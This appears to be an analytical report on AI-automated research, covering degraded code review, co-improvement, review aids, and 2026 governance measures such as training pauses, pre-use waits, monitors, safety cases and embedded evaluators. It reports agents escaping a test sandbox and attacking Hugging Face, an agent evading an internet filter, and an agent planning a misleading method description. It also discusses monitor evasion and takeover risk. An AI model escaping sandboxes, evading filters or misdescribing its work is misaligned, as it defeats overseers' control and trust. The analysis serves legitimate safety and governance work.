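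Many reviewers say their reviews have become shallower. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-written code, 47% said they now more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, and 19% said this happened less often. 49% more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes, and 26% met them less often. Only about 9% of those invited took part, so developers who were struggling with review may be overrepresented.

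This also makes a colleague's track record a weaker signal of risk. Reviewers used to look less closely at changes from colleagues who usually wrote good code, but now they often can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read. One developer told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the same scrutiny as an intern's.

The loss of skill is slower and harder to measure. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that machines take over the routine work that keeps people competent, then leave them to handle the unusual failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from several fields in which people who relied on AI became less vigilant or thought less critically. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now generated all their code.

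People may also have fewer chances to learn from one another. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents agreed that review now felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. At OpenAI, coding agents have become so good at fixing research infrastructure problems that one team stopped holding its office hours. OpenAI says this removed a bottleneck, and it probably did, but junior researchers may have learned a lot in those sessions.

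Some evidence goes against a general decline. Among the surveyed developers, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, which may be a better use of their time. They were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code. None of these studies tested whether AI researchers became worse at finding flawed research after they began to rely on agents.

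### Should people work with the agents or step back?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should aim for AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of AI that improves itself without them. They call this co-improvement. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together. Developers would create benchmarks for these collaborative skills and train models to do better on them, much as they now do for coding.

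Weston and Foerster, both at Meta, expect co-improvement to be faster than full automation because people and AI are currently good at different things. They point out that past breakthroughs often combined a new method with new data, and that researchers went down many dead ends before finding them. An AI partner that improves people's research should shorten that search. They also expect co-improvement to be safer, because people who take part in each step can see where the research is going and redirect it.

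Weston and Foerster don't test either claim. The strongest objection to their proposal is that people may add little except delay. In the August study, the 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than the 30 that didn't. If that is true of research generally, a laboratory that involves people in every step will fall behind one that doesn't. But the study involved much more limited collaboration than Weston and Foerster propose, since each person contributed one written idea and had no further part. Chen, Wen and Kirchner themselves suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods, which is fairly close to co-improvement.

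A person who works closely with an agent also won't necessarily judge its work independently. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer and trust models that tend to agree with them. Training models on how users rate them as collaborators might produce models that are pleasant to work with but rarely challenge a bad idea. Weston and Foerster also accept that successful co-improvement would eventually produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, so co-improvement would at most change how people reach that point.

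Some companies are already moving towards fuller automation. StrongDM, quoted by Newman and colleagues, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." This rule is more reasonable than it sounds, because approving a change without comment adds delay and perhaps very little protection, and it may make a company feel safer than it is. If people can't read every change, they may do more good by improving the tests that every change has to pass.

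The strongest objection to people stepping back is that safety then depends entirely on the tests, and most research tasks don't have good enough ones. When a test is flawed, the company needs people who understand the system well enough to notice and fix the test, but they will have had little practice. Keeping a human approver isn't enough on its own, because people tend to approve the wrong things when tasks are hard to supervise. For now, the number of interventions at OpenAI supports collaboration on longer tasks. The case for stepping back is strongest for work such as speeding up code, where a reliable test gives an answer in minutes.

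### What makes review easier?

In the August study, agents had to describe each method before training, so they couldn't invent a reason for its success afterwards. But these descriptions can still mislead readers. One agent planned to build training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in its private reasoning it decided to stress in its description that the data were "genuinely generic". Descriptions are therefore much more useful when a person or another model compares them with the code.

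The methods also became more complex during a run for all ten failures, so the highest-scoring ones probably take the longest to review. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed, so a team might be able to require simpler methods without losing much performance.

Developers seem to find explanations useful in ordinary code review too. When Newman and colleagues asked for the two most helpful measures apart from AI review, 27% of respondents chose having authors check their own work before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intentions. These are opinions, and the study didn't test whether either measure helps reviewers catch more faults.

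**Claims linked to evidence.** A reviewer can work faster if each number in a paper links to the run that produced it. If this reduced the time per method from 30 minutes to 10, a reviewer could check 240 of the 1,601 methods in a week instead of 80. The chance that a random sample would miss all 16 flawed methods would fall from 44% to 7%. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the experiment tested the right thing.

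Ding and colleagues describe the Robot Scientist, a system that ran yeast genetics experiments two decades ago and recorded its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. Most of the newer systems the researchers examined don't release such records, so they propose a reporting checklist that links each disclosure to the kind of failure it could expose.

**AI reviewers.** The main advantage of AI reviewers is that they can read everything. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI for review, and 78% of those asked thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. But developers who used it reported slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to try it. More than half said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half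 the time that relying on AI had made their own review inadequate.

An AI reviewer may also miss the same flaws as the agent that did the work, especially if both run on the same model, as they did in the August study. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of the 16 flaws, leaving about 3. A second reviewer whose mistakes are independent would leave fewer than one, but a second copy of the same model might leave all three. Some developers told Newman and colleagues that extra AI reviewers sometimes found the same issues again. According to Ding and colleagues, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. Using a model from another company should help, though the two models will have learned from much of the same text.

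A team can measure how many flaws its reviewers catch by hiding known ones among the methods. Suppose it plants 20 and the human reviewers catch 12. Their catch rate is about 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the AI reviewers caught the same 12, the human check may be adding very little. Planted flaws also give people a reason to stay alert, because a reviewer who approves everything will no longer be right almost every time.

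Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep up the skills the agents are replacing. All of this takes time away from producing more work. The company that He and colleagues studied officially measured success by the number of merged pull requests, so time spent on careful review or practice would not have counted.

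## What could keep people in charge as loops speed up?

When agents make more changes than people can review, people can still control the larger decisions: whether a training run continues, how much authority a new model gets inside the company, when the public gets it, and how fast the whole field moves. Companies, governments and outside researchers proposed rules for all four in 2026. Nearly all the rules are voluntary, and events have already tested several of them.

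### Before a training run continues

In July, agents OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause also followed early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities.

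OpenAI used the time to isolate agents' code more strictly and monitor more of their work. When the monitoring system flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff should then pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could keep working for about an hour after being flagged. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

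OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the largest run on 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

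During this second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, without waiting for something to go wrong. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries where accidents can be catastrophic already use safety cases.

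A safety case might argue that no agent will escape its training sandbox unnoticed. Suppose tests suggest that the sandbox fails in 1 run out of 100 and that monitors miss 1 escape in 10. If these failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in 1 run out of 1,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at hiding, and if monitors miss half of such escapes, the figure is 1 in 200. A good safety case would state the independence assumption so that a reviewer could challenge it.

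OpenAI describes safety cases as a "north star" but accepts that they may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers can't foresee. The rule would mainly protect safety, and its weak point is who reviews the safety case. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group, which may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may oversee them. Both have reason to take safety seriously, but neither is independent of OpenAI.

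### Before a model helps to build the next one

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model leaves its sandboxed research environment and employees start using it for practical work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. In the same announcement, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said the company might lengthen its own wait over time.

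The table shows how many generations of models a loop could produce in a year if each generation can start building the next only after the wait.

| Days needed to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 26 | 13 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 183 | 23 | 6 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days apart, so at today's pace a 14-day wait would mean about one fewer generation a year. The wait would make a much bigger difference if loops became very fast, but there could still be 23 generations a year, which would leave little time to examine each one. An investigation as long as METR's eleven-week one at Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

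A rule that makes developers wait before using a new model to build its successor protects both safety and human judgement, because people have time to test the model first. It doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Someone also has to decide what counts as a new model, because a loop that updates one model a little every day might never trigger the rule.

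Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't ready. Amodei said that no incident caused the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a rare case of a company slowing down before an accident forced it to, though the evidence comes from the company itself.

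### How fast is too fast?

Another of Anthropic's rules depends on the pace of research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets the rule's threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year. This doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and if continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since progress may not rise in proportion.

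On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier it had judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain.

An observed doubling would be hard to establish. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty stayed the same in proportion, the company would act at an estimate of about 2.5 if it waited for the whole interval to be above 2, but at about 1.4 if it acted as soon as the interval included 2. A rule that sets a threshold without a standard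 of proof therefore leaves the company a lot of discretion over when to act.

Letting expectations count allows earlier action, which is sensible because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is done. But outsiders can't check a forecast they can't see. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and it removed METR's account of the forecasts from the public record.

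METR has had some influence on Anthropic as an outside checker, or has at least been ahead of it in what it says publicly. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In August, Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read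 the later evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record critical development work and have AI search for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and risk reports that outsiders review. Another goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed in October, almost three months early, based on tests against its biological-weapons safeguards.

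These measures should protect safety, and good records would make the work easier for people to judge. But AI would do much of the reading, so the reviewers might share the researchers' blind spots. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

### Before a model is released

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic recently paused general releases of new frontier models. Holding models back from the public protects users and makes misuse harder, but it does little to control a research loop, which can still use unreleased models.

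The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October. In a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November, the AI Security Institute warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Toner and colleagues expect faster research to widen the gap between public and internal systems, which would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks. A rule that only delays releases could widen that gap further.

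Outsiders may not know what standard a released model has met, either. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but decided not to publish it. Secrecy may keep companies from preparing for particular tests, but it also keeps independent researchers from finding flaws in those tests.

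### Why companies want to slow down together

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a careful company that falls behind may lose its influence over the technology. But if two companies both adopt this rule, it will be weakest when the race is closest, because neither will pause while they are level. If one gets ahead, it may pause, but only until its rival starts to catch up.

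A joint slowdown would avoid this problem. Amodei called for one in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic's business plan also centers on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that fails. Investors who accept that plan may not welcome a long pause.

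The pauses so far are evidence that a company can slow down alone for weeks, but not that it would do so for a year while others kept going. When OpenAI paused in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta, which was speeding up.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could improve each company's safety work, and an auditor might catch a company that broke its own rules. But it is voluntary and has no legal force, and those provisions don't assure any company that its rivals will slow down.

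Governments have mostly proposed principles since then. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency next year. Under its four guardrails, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts could check developers' work, and the public could be confident that AI was a force for good. The guardrails don't specify what pace of research would be too fast. Inc. Russia reports that the AI Security Institute planned to publish draft industry standards within weeks of its November letter. The standards, also voluntary, would cover monitoring, risk management and the transparency of automated research.

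Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now calls for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of companies and societies. He proposes five main elements for a law. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei treats these as a minimum, but objects that even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate and that a company that races to set a good example also makes its rivals race.

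### Could outsiders tell if a company had closed the loop?

An agreement to keep people in charge needs evidence about what happens inside laboratories. Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND in October, found no systematic reporting on what share of research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. Toner and colleagues, at CSET, had pointed out in January that existing transparency laws don't focus on these indicators.

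The share of the work done by AI matters because the larger it is, the more each generation of AI shapes the next, as the AI Security Institute's primer of 30 November explains. The institute's letter of the same day reported that OpenAI's average researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour workdays of agent work each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. Regular figures like this would show a trend, but not whether people still make the decisions.

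Computing power is probably easier to audit, because data centres keep records of what their machines do, but a training job looks the same whether a person or an agent chose it. Tracing ideas is harder still, because some ideas at OpenAI have taken shape in conversations between researchers and agents. If companies reported the sources of their ideas anyway, the reports could also help outsiders notice when research is becoming less varied. The rules for training, internal use and release don't address that problem.

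A company could pause its largest training run without slowing its research much. If the pause freed 10,000 chips for six weeks, agents could use them to run about 20 million experiments that each take half an hour on one chip, like those in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures. After the pause, the company might train a better model than it would have otherwise. Slowing research would therefore require limiting experiments as well as large training runs, and small experiments are much easier to hide than large runs.

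Confirming that a person approves every change is not enough either, because that person may approve hundreds without reading them. An inspector could ask staff to explain recent decisions, or plant flaws to see whether staff catch them. Both checks require someone inside the company with broad access.

That is the main argument for embedded evaluators. METR has tried something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes getting access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies removed information important to METR's conclusions. At Anthropic in the autumn, METR got more access but could publish less of the key evidence.

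Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended these redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. This seems a real problem, although he acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive. A second independent team could read the full evidence under the same confidentiality and publish only whether it agrees. The public would then depend less on one evaluator, and rivals would not learn how to achieve the speed-up.

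Evaluators protect grounding by checking a company's claims about itself against evidence the company didn't select. They also help people judge safety, though they have to rely on tests that models may recognise as tests. They can't stop anything unless a company or a law gives them that power.

### Continue, slow down or stop?

People disagree about whether any of this should restrain research now. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* for continuing research with safeguards. He distinguishes "weak recursion", in which people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, as smiths used iron tools to make better iron, from "strong recursion", in which the technology plans and builds its successor alone.

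Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. He notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and people probably do much of the specifying. He supports laws that keep people in control, along with embedded evaluators, audits and incident reporting. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because monitoring, security and alignment research already depend on it.

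One kind of recursion may gradually turn into the other. People might first set the goals, then approve goals that agents suggest, and then approve them without much thought, with no clear moment when the change happened. Ball's safeguards would work only if evaluators could detect such a gradual change.

Others doubt that there is enough evidence for any strong response. Ball reports that David Holtz, a colleague at OpenAI, and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind were sceptical of METR's study. They argued that the redactions left it short on rigour and that rapid spending on computing might explain the gains. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but Ball answers that companies also use far more computing to run their models. METR acknowledges that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.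 There is also no proof that gains compound.

If the acceleration is smaller than it looks, a long slowdown would delay useful medicines and other benefits for little gain in safety. This is a good reason to be careful about restrictions that would cause such delays, but not to oppose reporting, because better data could help show who is right. But Toner and colleagues warn that data may not settle the matter, since experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

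Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, thinks companies should probably be slowing down already. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That is a personal judgement that no experiment can confirm, but his argument for acting early doesn't depend on the exact number. He argues that companies and governments need time to develop the security, shared standards and international coordination that would let them stop later.

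Some people want firmer limits. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz thinks the companies could stop, or others could stop them. He says a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away, and he expects it to go very badly. Such an extrapolation is weak evidence about dates. The better argument for stopping before full automation is that trying it would not be a safe way to learn if a misaligned system might prevent people from reversing the decision.

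A ban would still need a definition of full automation that evaluators could apply, and a way to check that every leading laboratory was complying. A joint slowdown would need much the same. If these take a year to develop, governments can spend a year gathering evidence first if full automation is two years away, but they are already late if it is ten months away. Since nobody knows the date, it makes sense to develop ways to verify a slowdown before agreeing on when to begin one.
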